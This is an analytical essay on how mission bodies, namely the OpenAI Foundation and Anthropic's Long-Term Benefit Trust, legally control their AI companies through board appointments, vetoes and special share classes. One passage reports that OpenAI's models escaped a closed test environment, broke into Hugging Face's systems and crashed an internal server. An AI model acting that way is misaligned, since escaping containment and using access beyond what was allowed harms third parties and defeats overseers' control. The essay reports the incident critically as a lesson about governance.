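# Board majority or reserved vetoes: how a mission body can hold power over an AI company

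## What forms can a mission body's power over a company take?

A mission body is a nonprofit, trust or committee whose job is to hold a company to its stated public purpose. Two leading AI developers have one. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a trust has the right to elect most of the directors of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The legal powers of these bodies differ considerably, and the differences matter most when a company's commercial interest conflicts with its public purpose.

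A company may want a mission body because it has to raise enormous sums from investors to train and run AI systems, but does not want purely corporate incentives to govern them. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared the corporate structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all three share the premise that AI will affect society too broadly for such incentives to govern it. Anthropic's founders thought they could not avoid the need for investment by staying small. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, that outside laws and norms did not yet restrain its developers, and that a company could lead on safety only if it also led commercially. (The three were the company's outside counsel and helped design the trust, so this is the designers' account.)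 Critics of OpenAI's later restructuring gave a similar reason for its nonprofit control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* describes that control as a way to harness market forces without letting them overwhelm the charitable purpose.

Lévesque doubts that any of these structures works, and concludes that the companies all end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest. To judge that claim, readers need to know what a mission body can legally do, starting with ordinary company law.

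### Boards, votes and special shares

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do. Unless the company's own rules require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can bind the company. The board usually chooses the chief executive and can dismiss them.

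Stockholders elect directors to oversee the business rather than running it themselves. They ordinarily get one vote for each share, and the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Control of most of the votes therefore brings control of most of the board, which in turn brings control over the chief executive.

A company can change the top of that chain in its charter, the founding document known in Delaware as a certificate of incorporation. The charter may create a separate class of stock whose holders elect one or more directors, and only those holders can remove those directors without cause. The statute does not make this appointment right depend on having money at stake. The Class T stock of Anthropic's trust is a single share that pays nothing and cannot be sold (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Founders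 can also hold a special class of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, also describes a founders' share with no economic rights and 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

### What a public benefit corporation leaves undecided

Both companies are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form Delaware introduced in 2013. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of a conventional corporation may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public square, refusing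 his offer would have breached their duties because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the directors of a PBC to balance three things: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the particular public benefit that its charter names. In Anthropic's charter, that benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

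The statute does not say how much weight directors must give each interest they balance. Directors owe no duty to the beneficiaries on account of the stated benefit, so a person harmed by an unsafe model cannot sue them for neglecting the mission. Only stockholders can bring that suit, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $50 billion, 2% is $1 billion of stock. A trust that holds only one unsaleable share would seem to fall short of either threshold, whereas the OpenAI Foundation, with about a quarter of the equity, would easily qualify.

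A plaintiff who got into court would also find it hard to win. A director satisfies the balancing duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The first Delaware ruling on this duty came on 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe a private PBC that raised money from two existing investors on terms that would lift their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. The court dismissed the case, holding that the directors' duty was to balance the three interests rather than to get stockholders the best price. The plaintiffs had complained mainly about money, as one would expect when only stockholders can sue.

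Public benefit corporation (PBC) status is not permanent. Cooley notes that since 2020 a company has not needed a supermajority of stockholders to adopt or give up the status. A PBC charter permits directors to put the mission ahead of profit in a given case. Whether they do so depends on who they are, and a mission body with an appointment right can choose them.

### Why the appointing body cannot give orders

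Delaware law does not allow a director elected by a trust to simply vote as the trust wishes. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and all its stockholders, so each director must exercise independent judgment and cannot defer to the wishes of a subset of the stockholders (Laster and Zeberkiewicz 2014). Dearlove (2020) quotes a 1987 decision in which the court said that directors elected by a special class owe no special duty to that class.

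*The Risks of Designated Directorships* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises three Delaware rulings from the spring of 2026 that show how the rule works in practice. In *Guilbeau v. Footprint*, a class of preferred stockholders had the right to name a director, who then joined the rest of the board in votes that cut back and finally eliminated the class's own rights. The court rejected the stockholders' argument that their agreement implied a promise to protect them. In *Zync v. Porsche*, an investor put its own employee on a three-member board. The company alleged that this director stalled urgently needed financing because he would not act without the investor's approval, and that the company had to shut down. The court has not yet decided whether that is true, but it allowed claims against both the director and the investor to go ahead.

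*DSM v. Demoulas*, which went to trial, comes closest to what a mission body might one day want to do. Over several years, a chief executive's sisters had appointed three outside directors to a board of five. Some of these directors consulted the sisters, and the directors later voted to remove the chief executive, who claimed that they were beholden to the sisters. The court found that the directors had used their own judgment and upheld the removal.

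A mission body may therefore pick directors who share its view of the mission, talk to them, and replace them if they disappoint it. It may not instruct them to do something it knows would harm the company. Gadinis told Ortutay that Anthropic's trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors". This limit also makes the PBC form matter to a mission body, because a director who votes to delay a profitable product for safety's sake can cite the charter, rather than the trust, as the reason.

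A right of consent lets its holder refuse a company action without going through a director. The law on such rights was unsettled until recently. A Delaware court found that a founder's right under a governance agreement to approve major transactions in advance violated the rule that the board manages the company. In 2024 Delaware amended its statute to let companies make governance contracts with stockholders, within the limits of the charter and state law. Mayer Brown now advises that a stockholder is typically better off holding a veto directly than through its director, who must use it in the company's interest.

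### The four forms

A mission body has full appointment control when it can appoint every member of the company's board. For example, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation has the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and can also remove them.

Under a phased majority, the mission body elects a minority of the board at first and a majority later, with the increases tied to set dates or events. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones.

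The third form combines a minority of board seats with vetoes over reserved matters, which are decisions, named in advance, that the company may not take without a particular holder's consent. A foundation might hold two of nine seats and a golden share, a single share with little or no economic value that carries the vetoes. The company could not then sell itself or rewrite its mission without the foundation's consent. Investors have long used such arrangements. An earlier Anthropic charter had a weaker version. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that certain matters on a confidential list needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director whom preferred stockholders elected.

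A mission committee is a standing committee that oversees the mission or safety. Its powers can range from advice to binding approval. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board has binding power to halt a model's release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit it.

A company can combine these forms, as OpenAI has. Its foundation appoints the board and runs the SSC, and six kinds of decision also need the foundation's written approval, including a change to the company's stated mission, a sale of material assets and most issues of new stock that carries a vote on directors.

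### Starting an action and stopping one

*Agency Problems, Legal Strategies, and Enforcement*, a work of comparative company law, distinguishes the right to appoint managers from the right to decide a particular question, such as whether a merger goes ahead. In practice, a mission body can use the first right to start company actions and the second to stop them.

A mission body with full appointment control can replace a chief executive only through the board. It must first persuade the directors it has already chosen. If they refuse, it has to remove enough of them to change the majority, appoint people who will consider the question afresh, and wait for the new board to vote. Then someone has to run the company, and its staff and investors have to accept the result. OpenAI's board completed the legal steps to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023, but he was back four days later.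 Still, a board majority lets a mission body initiate changes, while a veto only lets it refuse decisions such as a sale or a release. The holder of a veto cannot appoint a better chief executive, set up a safety team or order research.

A veto has the advantage that the holder only needs to refuse. The company must ask for consent, and while the holder refuses, things normally stay as they are. Much depends on what happens by default if the two do not agree. If the contract treats thirty days of silence as consent, the holder has only thirty days to object. A veto also covers only the decisions listed in advance, and a veto over releases may not apply to a model that is already in use.

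The power to block and the power to direct can overlap. A committee that can block a release can name the changes that would win its consent, which gives it some influence over what the company builds. A board majority can stop things as well as start them, but only if the decision reaches the board, which it may not. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that OpenAI's safety framework leaves the final judgment on whether a model is safe enough to release with the chief executive or a designated alternative. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on such a question.

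These powers are of little use to a body that learns of a decision too late. By law, a PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit only once every two years, and it need not publish the report. Mission bodies have had to bargain for more information. Anthropic's trustees get advance notice of certain key board actions and can request information, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customer confidentiality. The chair of OpenAI's SSC may attend every board and committee meeting of the commercial company and receives whatever its directors regularly receive.

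| Form | What it can start | What it can stop | What the company must tell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full appointment control | Replacement of any director and, through the board, of the chief executive | Anything that needs a board vote, if its directors agree | Nothing extra unless the charter or a contract provides for it |
| Phased majority | At first, replacement of its own directors only; later, the same as full control if its directors vote together | At first, very little; later, anything that needs a board vote, if its directors agree | Whatever the charter and its agreements grant, such as advance notice |
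| Minority seats with vetoes | Replacement of its own directors | The reserved matters | Any proposal on a reserved matter; its directors also see board papers |
| Mission committee | Usually nothing beyond a review; safety measures, if its powers are binding | Nothing if it only advises; a release, if its approval is binding | Whatever its terms of reference provide |

### Four tests

Speed here means the time between a mission body learning of a problem and its decision taking legal effect. That time is very different for a committee that must answer before a launch than for a trust that must first replace two directors.

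Resistance to capture is harder to measure. Capture happens when the people a mission body should check come to choose, inform, pay or override it. A body can be protected against one of these and still be exposed to another. For example, trustees with no financial interest in the company may still depend on its managers for everything they know about it.

Acceptability to investors is whether people will put money into a company on these terms, and at what price. Ortutay reports that shareholders generally do not prefer even the plain PBC form, because it gives the board more power than it gives them. A mission body takes more control away from shareholders.

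The last test is performance in the OpenAI crisis of November 2023, one of the few pieces of evidence available. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly tell how well such companies are governed when the law requires them to publish so little. The crisis tested only the structure that OpenAI had at the time, so the test for the other forms has to be a thought experiment about what a body with those powers could have done with the same directors, the same chief executive and the same few days.

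## How does full appointment control by a nonprofit work?

OpenAI has operated under full appointment control since 28 October 2025, when it completed what it calls a recapitalization. This changed its commercial arm from a limited liability company that capped investors' profits into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and no profit caps. OpenAI's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, describes the result as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

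The nonprofit nevertheless has less direct power than it had before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and staff of two advocacy groups critical of the change, says the nonprofit used to have management-level control of the business. OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have reduced it to a minority stockholder with a philanthropic programme. The attorneys general of California and Delaware eventually agreed not to oppose a version between these two. The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI Group's directors, must approve a short list of corporate decisions, and can intervene on safety through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), while Group's board decides everything else.

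OpenAI had earlier said that its nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The Foundation no longer has that right, and its only say over AGI comes from its general powers.

The Foundation received 26% of Group's equity, worth about $130 billion at the time. OpenAI's *Our structure* also describes a warrant, a right to receive more shares if Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. That worry is fair, because the nonprofit's main job is to say when to slow down.

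### Who can appoint directors, and who can remove them

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N common stock, rather than from the size of its stake. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation keeps its power over Group's board for as long as it holds Class N stock, and the memorandum sets no minimum holding. Raising money from new investors therefore shrinks the Foundation's share of the equity without weakening its right to appoint directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

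The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but does not use that word for the power to remove them. The same is true of the Delaware conditions as Delaware News (2025) summarises them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* nonetheless reported that the Foundation alone could both appoint and remove directors.

Under OpenAI Group's charter, a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can also remove a director, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the relevant article. But the charter bars stockholders other than the Foundation from removing more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

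If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other stockholders, who hold 74%, would need about nine in ten of their votes to reach the required two-thirds of the total. Further fundraising makes removal easier by diluting the Foundation's stake. If that stake fell to 10%, three-quarters of the other votes would be enough.

Even then, investors could not put their own people on the board, because the Foundation would choose the replacements. Group had nine directors in the autumn of 2026, so investors could remove three in a year. Not For Private Gain is right that they could use this power against a director who seemed too devoted to the mission. But removing a director this way is slow and takes a nearly unanimous vote, whereas the Foundation can do it with a vote of its own board.

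Dismissing the chief executive is harder than dismissing a director. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an e-commerce site's report on court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, says that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of Group's non-employee directors to vote for the dismissal. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The analysis comes from one side of the dispute, since it is by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was Musk's expert witness. Sam Altman, the chief executive, is the only employee on the board, so six of the other eight directors would have to vote to dismiss him, and three could prevent it.

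The Foundation could get around those three directors by removing them and appointing others. Full appointment control would therefore still let it replace the chief executive, but this would take two steps and involve two boards, whereas the old nonprofit board needed only a single vote.

### Six decisions that need the Foundation's consent

As well as choosing the directors, the Foundation holds vetoes. Paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's memorandum lists six things that OpenAI Group may not do without its prior written approval:

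- amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines;
- change the article of its charter that states its mission;
- agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event" (broadly, a merger or sale that hands the company to new owners), or sell material assets of the company and its subsidiaries taken as a whole;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other stock that carries a vote in the election of directors, or give existing stock such a vote, with an exception for certain uses of Class B common stock, such as paying for an acquisition;
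- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Foundation's rights as holder of the Class N stock.

These vetoes give the Foundation protection that appointing every director does not, because directors must use their own judgment and owe their duties to the corporation. A board that the Foundation chose with care might still conclude that a very high takeover offer was in the company's interest. The Foundation cannot order those directors to refuse the offer, but it can block the deal itself by withholding its consent.

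Three of the six items protect the appointment right by preventing the company from creating rival voting stock or rewriting the Class N terms. The other three cover the mission, the governance guidelines and the sale of the business. None of the six covers what OpenAI builds, whom it sells to or who runs it, so on those questions the Foundation has to rely on its directors or, where safety is involved, on the SSC.

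### The mission-only rule

OpenAI Group's charter removes a PBC's usual balancing duty on safety and security issues. For these issues, paragraph 8 of the memorandum requires the board to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

If a model is ready for release but its safeguards need another two months of work, a director under the ordinary PBC standard could count the lost revenue as a reason to release it now and weigh that against the risk. Under the mission-only rule, the loss to stockholders is not a permissible reason, so a director who votes for delay does not have to justify that loss to investors.

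The rule is less effective against arguments that present money as a means to the mission. A director could say that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead, and that a less careful rival would otherwise lead the field. This argument is about humanity's benefit, even if it also suits investors. The charter does not forbid it, and a court would have trouble telling whether a director was sincere or using it as a pretext.

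Much also depends on which decisions count as safety and security issues. The memorandum counts all actions of the SSC, but OpenAI has not published its own definition. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other areas, such as lobbying, where commerce and mission may conflict. A decision to oppose a safety law would probably be subject to the ordinary balancing test, even if it mattered more for safety than any single release.

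### Two boards with nearly the same members

All these powers belong to the Foundation's board, and nine of its eleven members also make up the entire board of OpenAI Group. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The memorandum required Kolter to be a director of the nonprofit only from the start, and gave OpenAI a year to designate a second such director. The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published on the agreement's first anniversary, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

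Christiano's appointment shows that the Foundation can pick someone willing to criticize the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But he has a vote only on the Foundation's board and is an observer on Group's board.

If all eleven members of the Foundation's board attend and a simple majority decides, removing a Group director takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano are the only members who don't also sit on the Group's board, so at least four of the votes must come from Group directors, possibly including the one facing removal.

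The vetoes have the same weakness. Suppose Group's board wants to sell a large part of the business. Its nine directors approve the sale and ask for the Foundation's written consent. The same nine people hold nine of the eleven votes on whether to give it. They are supposed to consider the question afresh, because as directors of the nonprofit they owe their duties to the mission and its public beneficiaries, whereas at Group they must balance several interests. Whether they can do so depends as much on psychology as on law, and Not For Private Gain doubts that even the best-informed directors acting in good faith could do it consistently.

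OpenAI's agreed remedy is to give nonprofit directors with two roles annual training on where their loyalties lie. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, outside lawyers and the chief compliance officer of OpenAI Group, the commercial company, provide the training.

Class N stock can let a mission body discipline a company, or it can make the company's existing leaders very hard to remove, depending on who votes the stock. Not For Private Gain points out that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, the appointment right would chiefly strengthen them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. It cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit board to fend off a takeover bid from Musk.

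### Has the Foundation used its control?

In September 2026 two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, reviewed OpenAI's compliance with the restructuring agreements point by point and published the result as Not For Private Gain (2026). They rated twenty commitments:

| Rating | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation holds the Class N stock; the mission is unchanged |
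| Presumed compliant | 8 | The six approval rights; training for directors on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up only of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | The second nonprofit-only director (since appointed); the first annual report on the mission |

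For eight of the twenty commitments, the largest group, the reviewers had to presume compliance because they saw no sign of a breach, though in several of these cases no sign would be visible from outside. They found the formal powers in place but did not report any instance of the Foundation removing a director or refusing one of the six approvals. The Foundation has visibly used its appointment right only to add directors. In July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, joined both boards.

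The absence of refusals does not prove neglect, because a company that expects a refusal may never ask. The SSC has also formally delayed models, so the Foundation is not wholly passive. The evidence about its staff is more troubling. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the recapitalization, and by September it still had no chief executive. It had hired people to give away money, but the reviewers could find nobody employed to help it oversee OpenAI Group.

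Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must provide the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. It is unusual for such a rule to favour the mission body, and the Foundation could presumably have used it to insist on a team of analysts. The agreement that contains the details is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Foundation asked for one.

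Testimony from Musk's lawsuit suggests why it might not have. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about safety research, and the Foundation was never meant to run laboratories. Still, Not For Private Gain has reason to find the answer worrying, because the chair of a body that can appoint and remove an entire board described it mainly as a charity that makes grants.

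The review's most serious charge, under the mission-only rule, is that OpenAI may have failed to put the mission first, as its charter requires. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One warning had come on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Another came on 4 July, when the AI agents crashed an internal server. Three days later, after a repair, the company resumed its cybersecurity tests.

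That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The rule governs how directors decide, but staff made the known decisions in this case. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that a director weighed profit against safety, or that the question reached the board. The incident may instead show that a rule about directors' reasoning does little when engineers settle a safety question and the board hears of it weeks later, if ever. The reviewers could not establish whether OpenAI had told the SSC about the earlier failures.

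### Would separate boards fragment control?

OpenAI put the Foundation's directors on Group's board to avoid fragmented governance between the two organisations, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission*.

There is a reasonable case for letting directors sit on both boards. A separate foundation board would know less about the business and learn of problems later. It might press for one strategy while the company's board pursued another, leaving staff and investors unsure which would prevail. Directors who sit on both boards already know what management has told the company, and can act on it without a briefing. In a field where a few weeks can matter, that could justify some loss of independence.

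Denmark is a useful place to test whether separation does this kind of damage, because nonprofit foundations there control many ordinary businesses, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Some of these foundations share most of their directors with the company, while others are largely separate from it. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, compared more than a hundred foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. They combined several features of each structure into a measure they called managerial distance, which rises as the foundation's board becomes more separate from the people who run the company.

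Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies tended to perform better economically when their foundations were more distant from them, and the association was statistically significant. This is the opposite of what we would expect if separation fragmented governance. They suggest that distance makes a foundation's board a "virtual owner". Its members see the company through its results, much as an outside investor would, and can judge the managers without having shared in their decisions, whereas a director who sits on both boards has to assess choices he or she helped to make.

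This correlation counts against OpenAI's reason for the overlap, at least as a general claim about foundations and companies, but the causation could be reversed. A large, well-managed company may find it easier to recruit two separate boards, while a struggling one may involve its foundation's directors in daily management.

A bigger difficulty is that the study measured business performance, while the fear about OpenAI's board is that it will attend to little besides the business. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that distance helps because it makes a foundation's board think like a profit-seeking owner, which is not what the attorneys general had in mind. Their result shows that separate boards need not harm a company, but it doesn't show whether separation also protects a mission that conflicts with profit.

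A foundation's job is also easier at a Danish industrial company than at an AI developer. Many of the Danish companies sell established products, and a foundation that meets a few times a year can judge a brewery fairly well from its accounts. An AI company's accounts contain almost nothing about whether its next model is dangerous. Few foundation-owned companies have ever needed as much outside capital as OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in March 2026 alone. Not For Private Gain estimates that this may have cut the Foundation's stake to about 22%. A distant board at OpenAI would need far better information than a Danish one, and technical staff to interpret it.

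But the Foundation's directors can stay informed about the company without voting on its board. Kolter and Christiano are observers on Group's board, so they can follow the company closely while owing their duties only to the nonprofit. If this works for two directors without fragmenting OpenAI's governance, it could probably work for six, enough to form a majority of the Foundation's board with no seat on Group's.

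## How does a phased majority work?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect directors to Anthropic's board but do not sit on it themselves, a separation the OpenAI Foundation lacks. Unlike the Foundation, the trust gained its power in stages. It began in 2023 with the right to elect one of five directors and can now elect four of seven. Four of its directors are known to have served together only once, for about five weeks.

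Anthropic traces the idea to 2021, when the documents for an early funding round provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to rework the legal structure and look for suitable people. When Anthropic closed its Series C round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds.

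The public benefit corporation (PBC) form lets directors weigh the public's interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created what it calls a different kind of stockholder, with no money at stake, that would eventually elect most of the directors. It expected the trustees to focus on extreme events rather than everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, even if a rival reached the market first.

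### Why start with a minority?

Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay. The trust was an experiment, and starting gradually would let the company correct mistakes. Anthropic also suspected that young companies often work best with simple governance and few parties to consult, while mature companies affect society more and need more checks.

A gradual start also suits early investors. When someone invested in Anthropic in 2023, the trust could elect one director and other stockholders elected the remaining four. That year's funding round also gave Series C and later investors a director of their own. Investors knew the trust would gain a majority, because Anthropic had promised it within four years, but they had time to see what sort of directors the trustees would choose.

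The trial was less useful as a test of the trustees themselves, because the company and its investors spent those three years watching the arrangement mostly under different trustees from those serving in October 2026. Of the five who began in 2023, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving by then. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists Shah's colleagues as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Stubbs. Bernanke and Stubbs both joined after the trust had gained its majority.

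The main drawback of phasing is that the trust's appointees could not outvote the other directors for nearly three years. At first the trust could appoint only one of the five directors, who could read the board papers and argue but could be outvoted four to one. Anthropic's second reason for waiting depends on the stakes being lower in a company's early years. That may be true of most companies, but an AI developer's models could become harmful before its governance is ready.

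The trust's seats depended on dates and on how much money the company had raised, neither of which measures how dangerous a model is. Funding is a rough proxy, since more capable models have tended to cost more to build. A charter could instead tie a seat to capability, such as the first model that crosses a threshold in the company's safety policy. But then the company's staff would decide when they came under closer supervision.

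### When did the trust fill its seats?

The trust has put four people on the board, one of whom has since left.

| Director | Joined the board | When the trust's right arose |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | 2023 |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | On a milestone that Anthropic's account does not date |
| Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official | February 2026 | On a milestone that Anthropic's account does not date |
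| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis | April 2026 | February 2026 |

The trust filled its first seat at least four months late. For the next two seats, Anthropic's account gives the four-year outer limit but not the milestones that fall within it, so any delay is hard to measure. Liddell's place in the table rests on an inference by loops, who notes that the announcement of his appointment did not say who had elected him and counts him as the trust's choice by process of elimination.

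The trust filled its fourth seat, and so gained its majority, about a year before the promised deadline. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the final prospectus, dates the trust's right to elect four directors to February 2026. Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April.

The trust soon lost that majority. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and the trust had still not replaced him as of 7 October. For at least four and a half months, the trust and the other stockholders had three directors each. Two of the five trustee positions were also empty until Stubbs joined in October. One had opened in August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

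It is unclear whether Kreps has a successor. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, a Reuters report on the October filing, mentions Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan but no fourth outside director. The prospectus cover says that the trust's directors will be a majority of the board's "authorized" members, which is true even when one of their seats is empty.

The trustees may have had good reason to take their time, since Anthropic supplies, buys from or competes with so many companies that experienced directors without a conflict may be hard to find. But few outsiders could have made them hurry. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if, alone or together, they have held at least 10% of the voting power in a defined group of shares for a year and keep it until the litigation ends.

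Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares normally carry no votes, so they would probably not qualify. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate enforcement rights. So if the trustees neglect their job, the people best placed to complain are the trustees themselves and the people they are supposed to check.

### Who elects the other three directors?

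Until Anthropic went public in November 2026, common stockholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, as directors. Preferred stockholders elected a third director, Yasmin Razavi. The new charter puts all three seats to a general stockholder vote and gives the founders control of that vote.

The company now has five classes of stock, which Anthropic describes in its prospectus:

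| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
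| T | The trust | The election and removal of the trust's directors | No |

Class F is a single share that lets the founders fill the three seats without anyone else's support. New share issues do not dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, so the ordinary stockholders would in effect decide. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

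The founders' 50.1% does not count in elections to the trust's seats. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust's and the founders' powers apply to different votes, so it makes no sense to add them together. Between them, the trust and the founders can choose the whole board. Public stockholders have a say only if the founders cannot agree or most of them have left.

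After the founders' share disappears, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies have used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, since a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one annual meeting. Staggered terms could also slow down the trust. If its four directors were spread across the groups, only one or two would come up for election each year, and to replace more, the trust would have to rely on its power to remove directors mid-term.

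### How secure is four votes out of seven?

When all seven directors attend, a motion needs four votes to pass. The trust's four directors can pass one on their own only if they all agree. If one dissents, the other three need a vote from one of the founders' three directors. The founders' directors can pass a motion if they vote together and persuade one of the trust's directors.

Suppose that each of the trust's directors has a one in ten chance of siding with management in a contested vote, and that each decides independently. The chance that all four vote against management is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so they would lose about one such vote in three. If the trust elected five of the seven directors, it could win with one dissenter, and under the same assumptions it would get at least four votes about 92% of the time. Real directors do not decide independently, because a persuasive chief executive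 would be talking to all of them. Still, a majority of one is fragile, and the original design of three directors out of five had the same weakness.

The trust also has no right to have its directors vote as a bloc, and a director who sides with management may be exercising the independent judgment that the law requires.

With one of the trust's seats empty, the board can divide three against three. Under Delaware's default rule a motion needs a majority of the directors present, so a tied motion fails. That favours the side that wants no change. If management already has the authority to release a model, three directors who want to delay the release cannot pass a motion to do so.

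Before the flotation, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tie, according to loops, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. With one director missing and six in office, Dario Amodei could therefore win a vote that split three-three. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would still have kept him in his job because the motion would have failed.

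It is unclear whether the tie-break survived the flotation. Zinner, Sharma and Popular AI describe the new arrangements for electing directors but don't mention it. If it did, it would matter even with a full board, because the same tie could arise if one trust director were ill or had to stand aside over a conflict of interest.

### The fourth seat and the employee vote

The trust may not be able to fill all four seats alone. Zinner and Sharma both report that one of the seats requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own, one short of a majority.

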